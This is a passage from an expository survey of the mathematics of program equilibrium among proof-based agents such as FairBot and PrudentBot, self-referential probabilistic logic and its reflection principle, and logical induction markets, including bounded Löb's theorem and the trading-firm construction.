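A modal agent has to treat two programs alike if PA proves that they always make the same moves. CliqueBot does not, so it is not a modal agent. Barasz and colleagues also proved that PrudentBot needs something like its DefectBot test. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent plays against it. If the agent and FairBot provably cooperate with each other, the agent's rule gives the same answer for FairBot as for CooperateBot, so it has to cooperate with both.

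### Why there is no best program

PrudentBot's results against these four opponents do not make it the best program overall, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Restricting the competition to modal agents, which cannot single out X by its code, does not help much. If two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot.

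Another possible standard is that no other program should be able to exploit a good program. But a tournament among modal agents would not reveal every program that fails this standard. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code therefore exploits JustBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because JustBot behaves just like FairBot and modal agents have to treat the two alike.

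Barasz and colleagues left open the possibility of a weaker definition of a best program. They thought PrudentBot might be good enough against the modal agents it would be likely to meet, since meeting a TrollBot by accident is unlikely, but they had no formal way to express this.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined so far may search forever, so no computer could run it. Critch studied a version, FairBot with limit k, that considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. This program always finishes, but a low limit can make it miss obvious facts. Critch, Dennis and Russell illustrate this with CUPOD and DefectBot. If CUPOD's limit is 10 characters, no proof that DefectBot defects will fit, so CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

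For two FairBots to cooperate, the proof of their cooperation has to fit within the limit. Critch showed that it does when k is large, using a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Write □ₖx for "x has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. The theorem is:

If ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then there is a threshold K such that ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

The function f limits proof length and has to grow fast enough with k. The required growth rate depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the theory has to describe and check it. Critch expects the expanded length to be roughly proportional to the original in a well-designed proof system. If so, any f that outgrows the logarithm of k is enough. For FairBot, p(k) is "two FairBots with limit k cooperate" and f(k) is k, which is far more than enough.

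The logarithm comes from the number of digits needed to write k. Löb's argument gives a single proof, of fixed length, that FairBots cooperate for every limit k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k adds few characters, mainly the digits of k, and a limit of a billion has only ten digits. So once k is large enough, the whole proof fits within the limit. The proof does not follow the two searches step by step, so it avoids the feared regress.

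Critch also proved a more general result about programs he calls G-fair. A G-fair program cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The proof can have up to k characters plus an allowance, G, that increases with the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate whenever both their values of k exceed a threshold that depends on the pair. The programs may have different values of k and completely different code. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published this work in 2019.

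The theorem shows that a threshold exists but gives no value for it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold for FairBot as an open problem, and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two particular programs and finding the smallest k at which they cooperate. Proof search can also be too slow, because a program that tries every possible string in turn needs time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order, and that two programs that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. This is true, but someone would then have to supply the proof or a good method for finding it.

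Limiting proof length is also harder for PrudentBot than for FairBot. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues wrote that readers could build a bounded version of every agent in their paper. Critch and colleagues were less sure in 2022, and listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. PrudentBot's DefectBot test may require a proof that another program's search fails. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a search can fail even when no proof of its failure fits within the same length limit.

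Duclaux and colleagues settled several of the open problems from 2022 and checked their results in the proof language Lean. One problem was what happens when FairBot plays CUPOD with the same limit. CUPOD is FairBot with the two moves swapped, but Critch and colleagues noted that this symmetry is not quite enough to show that the two programs make opposite moves, because swapping the moves in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues therefore built a proof system in which swapping the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" turns any proof into another proof of the same length. In this system the two programs do make opposite moves, and since CUPOD cannot exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

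### When proof strength decides the outcome

A forum post, *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), argues that cooperation through Löb's theorem is fragile because it can depend on exactly which theory each agent uses. Someone confident that PA and PA+1 are both sound should hardly care which one an agent reasons in, but the choice can determine whether two agents cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate even if one uses PA and the other PA+1, but a slight change to one of the programs can make the difference in proof system matter. Barasz and colleagues define a family of agents called WaitFairBot, numbered by K. When K is 0, WaitFairBot cooperates if PA is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. Since almost everyone believes that PA is consistent, one would expect WaitFairBot to behave just like FairBot.

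Suppose WaitFairBot plays a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that WaitFairBot cooperates. Any such proof would also establish that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, so FairBot defects. WaitFairBot then has no proof of cooperation either, and both get a payoff of 1. If FairBot searches in PA+1 instead, it finds its proof, because PA+1 ignores level 0, the only level at which WaitFairBot defects against this opponent. WaitFairBot also finds a proof that FairBot cooperates, and both get 2.

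Moving to a stronger theory only postpones the problem. With a larger K, WaitFairBot's extra condition is that a theory further up the series PA+1, PA+2 and so on is consistent. According to Barasz and colleagues, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. Even 99.9 per cent confidence that all these theories are consistent would not help a modal agent, because its rule depends only on proofs.

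## A first attempt at probabilities for self-referring sentences

A modal agent's rule doesn't allow for uncertainty, but real programs make mistakes. One reader of *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a forum post about Löb's theorem and trust between machines, asked whether even a tiny chance of error in the theorem prover would ruin the argument. Another replied that a real reasoner would have to use probabilities, but that researchers did not yet understand how to apply them to logical statements.

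The usual way to put probabilities on sentences, as Laskey (2009) describes it, gives probability 1 to everything the axioms imply and 0 to everything they rule out. Each possible world in which the axioms hold has some weight, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. A theorem is true in all these worlds, so its probability is 1, even if its proof is very long or nobody has found it. This assumption is called logical omniscience.

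Someone who has noticed that all ten digits turn up about equally often in pi should give a probability of roughly 10 per cent to the claim that its 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7, according to MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*. But a long enough calculation would settle the question, and that calculation can be written as a proof in arithmetic, so standard probability theory allows the claim only a probability of 0 or 1.

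The first probabilistic system from MIRI's workshops did not address this problem. It dealt with self-reference, which had caused the trouble for agents that act on proofs.

### A loophole in Tarski's theorem

In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski showed that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If one could, the diagonal lemma would yield a liar sentence, equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true.

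MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two common responses to the liar sentence. One is to use a series of languages, each able to discuss truth only in the languages below it, similar to the descending series of theories that proof-based agents had to use. The other is to call the liar sentence neither true nor false, but this also leaves many ordinary statements about the language undefined, and there is no way to test within the language which ones.

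Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a third response in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their language has a symbol for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to the language's own sentences, instead of a symbol for truth.

Self-reference alone does not make probability theory inconsistent. In a 2009 online discussion, *self-referential probability theory*, Abram Demski argued that it would, by analogy with the liar paradox. Another participant pointed out that the liar argument relies on inferring "x is true" from "x", whereas "x has probability 1" does not validly follow from "x".

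The difficulty arises when the probabilities also have to be right about themselves. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* describes an assignment that gives x probability 1 but gives the sentence "x has probability 1" probability 0. The ordinary rules of probability permit this, so we need a reflection principle to exclude it, which is a rule about how accurately the assignment must describe its own values.

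Write Pr(x) for the probability that the reasoner actually gives to x, and P(x) for the expression inside the language that is meant to stand for it. The difference is like that between ⊢ x and □x. The most natural principle would be this, for all rational numbers a and b:

a < Pr(x) < b if and only if Pr(a < P(x) < b) = 1.

No assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle. Let K be the sentence P(K) < 1, "my probability is below 1". By the principle, Pr(K) is below 1 if and only if the reasoner assigns probability 1 to P(K) < 1. But P(K) < 1 is K itself, so Pr(K) would be below 1 if and only if it equaled 1.

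Christiano and colleagues kept only one direction:

If a < Pr(x) < b, then Pr(a < P(x) < b) = 1.

A reasoner who gives x a probability of 0.7 is then certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and so on, but need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7. Part of the other direction follows automatically:

If Pr(a ≤ P(x) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ Pr(x) ≤ b.

If Pr(x) were above b, for example, the reasoner would be certain that P(x) > b and would assign zero probability to P(x) being between a and b. So the only thing the reasoner can get wrong about a probability is whether it is exactly at a boundary.

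### The 30 per cent sentence

Yudkowsky illustrated the principle in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call it G, so that G is equivalent to P(G) < 0.3. We can try different values for its probability:

| Value tried for Pr(G) | What the reasoner must then be certain of | Value this allows for Pr(G) |
|---|---|---|
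| 0.2 | P(G) < 0.3, so G is true | 1 |
| 0.4 | P(G) > 0.3, so G is false | 0 |
| 0.3 | P(G) is as close to 0.3 as anyone cares to ask | anything from 0 to 1 |

The only consistent value for P(G) is 0.3. The reasoner is certain that P(G) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it gives a 30 per cent chance that P(G) is slightly below 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is 0.3 or higher. G is in fact false, because P(G) is exactly 0.3.

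It is harder to show that one assignment can satisfy the principle for every sentence at once, including sentences that refer to each other's probabilities. The table suggests how. Plot the value tried along the horizontal axis and the values allowed along the vertical one. The graph stays at 1 until 0.3, drops straight down to 0, and stays there. It has to cross the diagonal line where the two values are equal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this observation to infinitely many sentences. The proof goes roughly as follows:

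1. Consider all assignments that obey the ordinary rules of probability and give the axioms probability 1. A weighted average of two such assignments is another one, which is among the conditions that Kakutani's theorem requires.
2. For each assignment p, list every true statement of the form "p(x) is strictly between a and b", using the symbol P for p.
3. Match p with all the assignments that give probability 1 to everything on its list. There is always at least one, because if we interpret P as p, the whole list is true.
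4. By Kakutani's theorem, some assignment matches itself. It gives probability 1 to everything on the list of facts about itself, as the reflection principle demands.

The theorem also requires the matching to have no sudden breaks, which is why the inequalities must be strict. If p(x) is strictly between a and b, it stays between them under any small enough change in p. An exact statement such as "p(x) = 0.3" may become false after even the slightest change.

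Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop. According to Yudkowsky, the four researchers spent the week proving that successive versions could not work, then found this version a day after the workshop was due to end. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) records that Christiano presented it at Harvard that October.

### Where Löb's proof breaks down

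Yudkowsky introduced the result as a new approach to the Löbian obstacle. But if Löb's theorem also held with "has high probability" in place of "has a proof", the obstacle would return. Whether the theorem holds in that form depends on how the three derivability conditions carry over to high probability.

Necessitation is no problem, because every theorem has probability 1. Distributivity holds with some loss. Suppose a reasoner gives 90 per cent to "x implies y" and 90 per cent to x. Each can fail in a separate 10 per cent of cases, so this secures only 80 per cent for y:

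| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| x and y both true | 80% |
| x true, y false | 10% |
| x and y both false | 10% |

The implication is false only in the second row and x is false only in the third, so each has a probability of 90 per cent. In general, the doubts from each step add up, so a long argument needs very high confidence at every step.

Internal necessitation, □x → □□x, must also be weakened slightly. A reasoner who assigns x a probability of at least 91 per cent can be certain that x's probability is above 90 per cent, but perhaps not that it is at least 91 per cent.

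To see what this does to Löb's proof, suppose that a system can prove that its own probabilities follow these rules. Suppose it also proves, for some sentence y, that if y has a probability of at least 89 per cent, then y is true. Let L be the sentence "if L has a probability of at least 90 per cent, then y". The system can now reason as follows, allowing one percentage point of doubt wherever it needs some:

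1. Suppose that L has a probability of at least 91 per cent.
2. Then "if L has at least 90 per cent, then y" has a probability of at least 90 per cent, because it is what L says and the system is at least 99 per cent sure of that.
3. "L has at least 90 per cent" has a probability of at least 99 per cent, by internal necessitation with a point of slack.
4. So y has a probability of at least 89 per cent, by distributivity.
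5. So y is true, by the assumption about y.

The system has proved that if L has a probability of at least 91 per cent, then y. The next step in Löb's argument is to conclude that L is true. But L is the claim that y follows if L's probability is at least 90 per cent, and the system hasn't proved this for probabilities between 90 and 91 per cent. Reducing the slack narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The original proof has no such gap because □L → □□L has the same box on both sides.

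Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, found the same problem by comparing the two proofs line by line. The reflection principle works for strict inequalities, but Löb's argument needs the condition on L to be strict at one step and not strict at another.

No cleverer proof can make Löb's theorem hold for probabilities if the system can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Let ⊥ be a contradiction. The system proves that ⊥ is false, so it can prove that "not ⊥" has a probability of at least 99 per cent, and therefore that ⊥ has a probability of at most 1 per cent. This makes the statement "⊥ has a probability of at least 90 per cent" provably false. Since a false statement implies everything, the system proves "if ⊥ has a probability of at least 90 per cent, then ⊥". If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the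 system would then have to prove ⊥.

Peano arithmetic does not support this reasoning about its own proofs, because it cannot prove its own consistency. With probabilities, high confidence in "not ⊥" rules out high confidence in the contradiction ⊥.

The failure of the theorem removes one reason to think that a probabilistic agent cannot trust an equal, but it does not show how an agent that could do so would work. Yudkowsky wrote that the obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

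The move to probabilities also loses the argument that two FairBots cooperate. That argument relies on Löb's theorem, which implies that a sentence asserting its own provability is provable. Maurmann had hoped for a similar result about sentences such as "my probability is above 30 per cent", but the reflection principle allows such a sentence a probability of 0, 0.3 or 1, and he found no way to narrow this down. So if two agents each cooperate when they think the other probably will, the principle alone does not determine whether they cooperate. Later work recovered some cooperation through a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem.

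### The price of reflection

The fixed-point argument shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to calculate it. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that any such assignment is uncomputable. Suppose a program could calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy. It could then go through all sentences in order, adding each sentence or its negation to the axioms, whichever it could confirm had a positive probability given its earlier choices. This would produce a consistent theory that includes arithmetic, proves or disproves every sentence and has axioms a computer can list, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows is impossible.

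The assignment can also give probability 1 to a false sentence. K, the sentence "my probability is below 1", is an example. If Pr(K) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this by reflection, and so would be certain of K, which is a contradiction. Therefore Pr(K) = 1, and K is false. One commenter on the same post used this example to object to treating "has probability 1" as if it meant "is provable". An agent that acts on whatever has probability 1 might act on a falsehood, which a proof-based agent with a sound theory never does.

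K leads to a stranger set of beliefs. The reasoner is certain that P(K) is less than 1, and therefore that it falls short of 1 by more than 1/n for some whole number n. But Pr(K) is in fact 1, so for any particular n, such as 10 or 1000, reflection makes the reasoner certain that the shortfall is less than 1/n, which rules that n out.

Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, pointed out that the construction violates the Gaifman condition, which says that the probability of "some number has this property" must be the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "one of the numbers up to n has it". An agent with such beliefs could be certain that a button will eventually be pressed, and also certain, for every date, that nobody will have pressed it by then. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that Christiano's logic does fail the procrastination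 paradox.

Finally, the reasoner cannot be certain of the reflection principle. K is the sentence "P(K) < 1", and the reasoner is certain of it. If it were also certain that its probabilities obey the principle, it would conclude that "P(K) < 1" has probability 1. Since that sentence is K, it would also be certain that P(K) = 1, which is a contradiction. This is a serious limitation for a theory of self-trust, because the designers can see that the reasoner's beliefs about itself are accurate but the reasoner cannot, much as we can see that arithmetic is sound although this can't be proved within arithmetic.

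A weaker principle avoids this last problem. It requires only that the reasoner's estimates of each of its own probabilities be correct on average, so estimates that are too high can balance others that are too low. An assignment can satisfy this principle and also give probability 1 to the claim that it does.

### What philosophers proposed

Philosophers of logic reached the same difficulty by a different route. Michael Caie used a sentence like G, with a threshold of one half, to argue that rational beliefs need not obey the laws of probability. Campbell-Moore argues that designing a language to ban such sentences would ban too much. Suppose a candidate, Smith, says that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins the election, he has unknowingly made a claim about his own probability for that same claim.

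Her own theory extends one that Saul Kripke proposed for truth in 1975. It evaluates sentences across a set of possible worlds in stages, starting with sentences that mention neither truth nor probability. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and at some stage a sentence is true in the first, false in the second and not yet settled in the third. Its probability is then between 1/3 and 2/3. Later stages may settle the sentence in the third world, but they never settle some self-referring sentences, whose probabilities remain ranges.

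So Campbell-Moore gives up exact probabilities for some sentences, whereas Christiano and colleagues gave up exact self-knowledge. Her approach lets her keep a form of introspection, in which the reasoner is certain that a sentence has at least a given probability whenever that is *true*. For a paradoxical sentence, the claim about its probability may never count as true in the theory, so this guarantee may not apply. Her theory can also satisfy a suitable version of the Gaifman condition.

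Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, looked instead for basic axioms that allow self-reference and still give every sentence a single value. They include the rule that anything provable from the axioms has probability 1, but reject the idea that whatever has probability 1 is true. They argue that people reasonably give probability 1 to simple observations, even though these could have been otherwise. The sentence K, which is false but has probability 1, is therefore less of a problem on their view.

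Their axioms allow little self-knowledge. They become inconsistent if we add the principle that whenever a sentence has probability 1, the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. The same happens if we add the principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen considered uncontroversial, that x should have probability a on the supposition that your own probability for x is a.

Cieśliński and colleagues also tried adding the Gaifman condition as an axiom. The resulting theory is consistent, but it proves that some number has a certain property while also proving, for each individual number, that it does not. They consider this "almost as bad as full inconsistency" and recommend the version without the condition. This suggests that the trouble with infinite cases extends beyond the 2013 construction and is hard to avoid in a theory that assigns a single value to every sentence.

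All of these theories still assume logical omniscience, so each gives the claim about the distant digit of pi a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

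## Logical induction: probabilities from a market in sentences

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues presented in 2016, drops the assumption of logical omniscience. Its probabilities can change with more thinking, even without new observations.

The theory starts with a deductive process, a program that releases a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) that has a proof of at most n characters. The process is like a community of mathematicians adding checked proofs to a database.

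Alongside this process, a market posts a price for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75 per cent. The market has to buy and sell shares at the prices it posts. A good market should price a sentence sensibly long before the deductive process proves or refutes it.

### What counts as exploiting the market

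A traditional argument for the laws of probability uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person accepts as fair but that together are certain to lose money. Someone whose probabilities break the laws is open to a Dutch book. But so is anyone who bets against a person who knows one more logical fact, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is completely safe. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the requirement by considering only betting strategies that a reasonably fast program can produce, and by allowing the market to lose money as long as no strategy can win an unlimited amount.

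A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ steps. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into an order to buy or sell shares. The formula must be continuous, so a small enough change in prices changes the order only slightly.

The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, and the deductive process has settled only some of them. A world is plausible on day n if it labels every sentence true or false, respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", and makes true every sentence the process has released so far. Such a world may still contain a contradiction that the process has not yet ruled out, such as a digit of pi being both odd and even.

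A trader **exploits** the market if its net worth, considered across every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Such a trader risks a finite amount, with no limit on what it could gain. A market meets the **logical induction criterion**, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose E is the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" and O is "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd". The market prices E at 20 cents and O at 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares of each for a total of $5.

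| World | Value of the shares | Trader's net worth |
|---|---|---|
| E true, O false | $10 | +$5 |
| E false, O true | $10 | +$5 |
| both false | $0 | −$5 |
| both true | $20 | +$15 |

At first all four worlds may be plausible. Once the process releases a proof that exactly one of the sentences is true, only the first two worlds remain plausible, and the trader has gained $5 without knowing which sentence is true. Suppose this proof comes out on day 10 and the trader makes the same purchase every day at the same prices. Its worst plausible position is a loss of $45 on day 9. From day 10 on, it is ahead by at least $5 for every purchase it has made, so its gains have no limit and it exploits the market.

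A trader can therefore correct the market without making predictions of its own. It needs to know only one small fact, such as that two prices should add up to a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method for predicting observations. That method combines hypotheses, each of which has to predict everything observed.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that defining "efficient" as polynomial time is not crucial. A market that has to withstand only faster, simpler traders would be quicker to run but would pick up fewer patterns.

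### Merging all the traders into one

The main theorem is that for any deductive process, a computable market meets the criterion. The proof gives an algorithm, which has to defend against infinitely many traders at once. It first combines them into a single trader, the trading firm:

1. **List the traders.** No general method can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program only for the number of steps that its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
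2. **Give them budgets.** For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a version that can never lose more than $b in any plausible world. It scales down trades that might break the limit and stops trading if the original trader has already lost that much. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so some budget is large enough to leave its trades unchanged.
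3. **Add them up.** The k-th trader joins the firm on day k. Its version with budget b gets a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so later traders and larger budgets count for less. With these weights, the whole firm can never lose more than $2.

If any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and the rest of the firm can lose at most $2. So the algorithm only has to stop the firm from exploiting the market.

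### Prices at which the firm cannot profit

Each day the algorithm computes the firm's strategy before it posts any prices. It can do this because the strategy is a formula that covers every possible set of prices. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the firm has nothing to gain.

To prove that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule that raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the firm wants to buy, or lowers it by the number the firm wants to sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. The rule is continuous because the firm's strategy is, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At these prices, the firm buys shares only in sentences priced at $1 and sells shares only in sentences priced at $0, so it cannot profit in any world.

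To apply the rule to E and O, suppose that whenever their prices add up to less than $1, trader A buys a number of shares of each equal to half the shortfall in dollars. If the total is above $1, it sells shares of each equal to half the excess. At 20 and 30 cents the shortfall is $0.50, so A would buy a quarter of a share of each. The rule then adds 25 cents to each price, which gives 45 cents for E and 55 cents for O. These add up to $1, so A stops trading.

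Any other pair of prices that adds up to $1 would also satisfy A. Other traders narrow the choice:

| Traders in the firm | Price of E | Price of O |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 45 cents, or any other price | $1 minus the price of E |
| A and B, which buys E below 50 cents and sells it above | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| A, B and C, which is like B but aims for 40 cents and has half its weight | about 47 cents | about 53 cents |

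In the last row, B still places orders to buy E and C still places orders to sell it, but their weighted orders cancel, so the firm as a whole makes no trade. The price is a compromise between the traders. If C keeps losing money on sentences like E, its versions with small budgets drop out one after another. Only those with larger budgets and smaller weights remain, so C has less and less effect on prices.

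The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm uses an approximation. It goes through lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. It can check each list in a finite time because the firm's strategy mentions only finitely many sentences. The firm's gains over all days then total at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. The firm therefore does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does either.

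The 2013 reflection principle also relied on a fixed point, but that one covered all sentences at once and no program could compute it. Logical induction needs only an approximate fixed point for a finite number of sentences each day.

### What every logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm only to meet the criterion. They derive a long list of other properties from the criterion, so these hold for any logical inductor. Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked a given property, some efficient trader could exploit them.

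The price of each sentence converges to a limit. If the price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could exploit the market by buying low and selling high forever, as long as it limited how many shares it held. If the trader instead bought 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second, 1000 in the third and so on, it would profit each time, but this would not count as exploitation because the amount at risk would grow without limit.

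**Coherence in the limit.** The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The price of every theorem converges to 1 and that of every refutable sentence to 0, and if x implies y, then y's limiting price is at least as high as x's. An earlier algorithm by Demski also had this property. Assigning reasonable probabilities before a proof is found is harder than getting the theorems right eventually, which a program could do by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing it to 1 when it finds a proof.

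**Learning patterns before they are proved.** If a fast program can write out an endless list of theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n tends to 1, even if the proofs are extremely long. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof shows this for all inputs. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program. So for large enough n, a logical inductor gives the n-th sentence a price near 1 on day n, even if running the program would take until day 2ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

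The prices also eventually reflect relationships between sentences. In the same example, the probabilities of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to nearly 1 by day n, even while nobody knows which sentence is true. This corrects the mistake in the example of E and O for a sequence of similar cases.

One example is a list of sentences of the form "the k-th digit of pi is 7", where the positions k grow so fast that nobody can compute the digits in time. If the digits are unpredictable, the price of the n-th sentence on day n tends to 10 cents. "Unpredictable" here means that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite part of the list in which 7 turns up at a rate other than 10 per cent. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense, so the result is conditional. Each price still goes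 to $0 or $1 once the deductive process settles the digit.

In such cases good probabilities can look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a list of sentences divided into runs, each ten times as long as the one before. The sentences in a run are either all true or all false, depending on a single unpredictable digit. A reasoner should give each sentence 50 per cent, but at some points almost all the sentences so far will have turned out true, and at others almost all false. For lists like this, the theorems guarantee only that the average probability will repeatedly match the frequency of true sentences, not that it will stay close to it.

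If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price instead sank towards 0, a trader with $1 could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, and so on. The trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, and the axioms would never rule out a world in which each was worth $1.

PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A logical inductor that learns from PA's theorems becomes confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length, long before anyone could check all the proofs. This holds even if the length grows with n as fast as any computable function. But the inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent. The same is true of many other statements about all numbers, so logical inductors violate the Gaifman condition, as the 2013 system did. Any computable method whose beliefs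 are coherent in the limit must violate it.

### Sentences about the market's own prices

The prices are the output of a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them, and a logical inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. For each day n, there is a sentence "on day n, the price of x is between 60 and 70 cents". On that day, the inductor gives this sentence a probability near 1 if the price of x is clearly inside the range, and near 0 if it is clearly outside. The theorem doesn't cover prices very close to 60 or 70 cents, but this margin shrinks to zero as n grows.

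Such sentences can also produce a version of the liar paradox. Let Gₙ be the sentence "the price of Gₙ on day n is below 30 cents". If it is, Gₙ is true and its shares are worth a dollar; otherwise they are worth nothing. A trader that bought at any price below 30 cents and sold at 30 cents or above would leave the market with no stable price.

Continuity prevents this, because a trader whose order changes gradually from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. The price of Gₙ on day n tends to 30 cents and gets so close that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks what probability you give the claim "at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent". The more confident you become that the claim is true, the more reason you have to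 doubt it, and doubting it gives you reason to believe it.

In the 2013 system, the corresponding sentence was false because its probability was exactly 0.3. In logical induction, each day's price is an ordinary fraction equal to 0.3 or slightly above or below it, so some of the sentences Gₙ are true and others are false. As the list gets longer, the share of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to 30 per cent. Anyone who runs the algorithm can check which are true.

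### Guarantees without a date

All these results are asymptotic, meaning that they hold in the limit of long running time. "The price tends to 1" means that for any margin, such as 1 per cent, there is some day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. The theorems give no way to work out which day. They cover endless lists of sentences and the price that a single sentence eventually settles at, so they guarantee nothing about the probability that a logical inductor gives today to a claim about one particular digit of pi.

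Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change a logical inductor's prices in any way on a finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. A market could price every sentence at 0 for its first billion days and still meet the criterion. Traders would win a large but finite amount of money in that time, and the criterion forbids only unlimited gains.

A better algorithm cannot remove this limitation completely. Suppose that for every theorem x and every margin, a program could calculate a day after which x's price must be within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable:

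- Search for a proof of the sentence, and at the same time watch its price on the days after each calculated date.
- If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof.
- If it is not a theorem, its price tends to a limit below $1, so sooner or later it misses one of the dates.

One of these two things would always happen, so the method would decide whether any given sentence is provable. No program can do this for a theory that includes basic arithmetic, so no program can calculate the dates.

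With logical induction, the move from proofs to probabilities loses a guarantee about timing. An agent that finds a proof in a sound theory can rely on the conclusion immediately. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to far more sentences, including ones that no proof will ever settle, but no theorem establishes whether those probabilities are good yet on the day an agent has to act.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". They do not give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices. They expect a trade-off between the time it takes to calculate each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to become accurate, but leave its form as an open question.

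The algorithm as described is slow because, to test one list of prices, it works out the firm's gain for every combination of truth values of the sentences the firm trades. For 100 sentences, that is about 10³⁰ combinations, and the algorithm may have to test a huge number of lists before it finds a suitable one. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for practical use, but hoped it would inspire faster methods. Solomonoff induction is not even computable, yet it shares its basic idea with practical methods that combine many predictors.

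### Why it matters that the algorithm works for every process

The criterion is relative to one particular deductive process, which makes it easier to meet than it appears. Suppose that PA does not settle some sentence x, and that the process will add x as an axiom on day 1,000,000. Someone could build a market that treats x as certain from the first day. By a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues about adding assumptions to a logical inductor, such a market can meet the criterion for this process, even though its certainty was only a lucky guess. If the process adds "not x" instead, the market will keep pricing x at about a dollar, and a trader can exploit it by selling shares of x every day.

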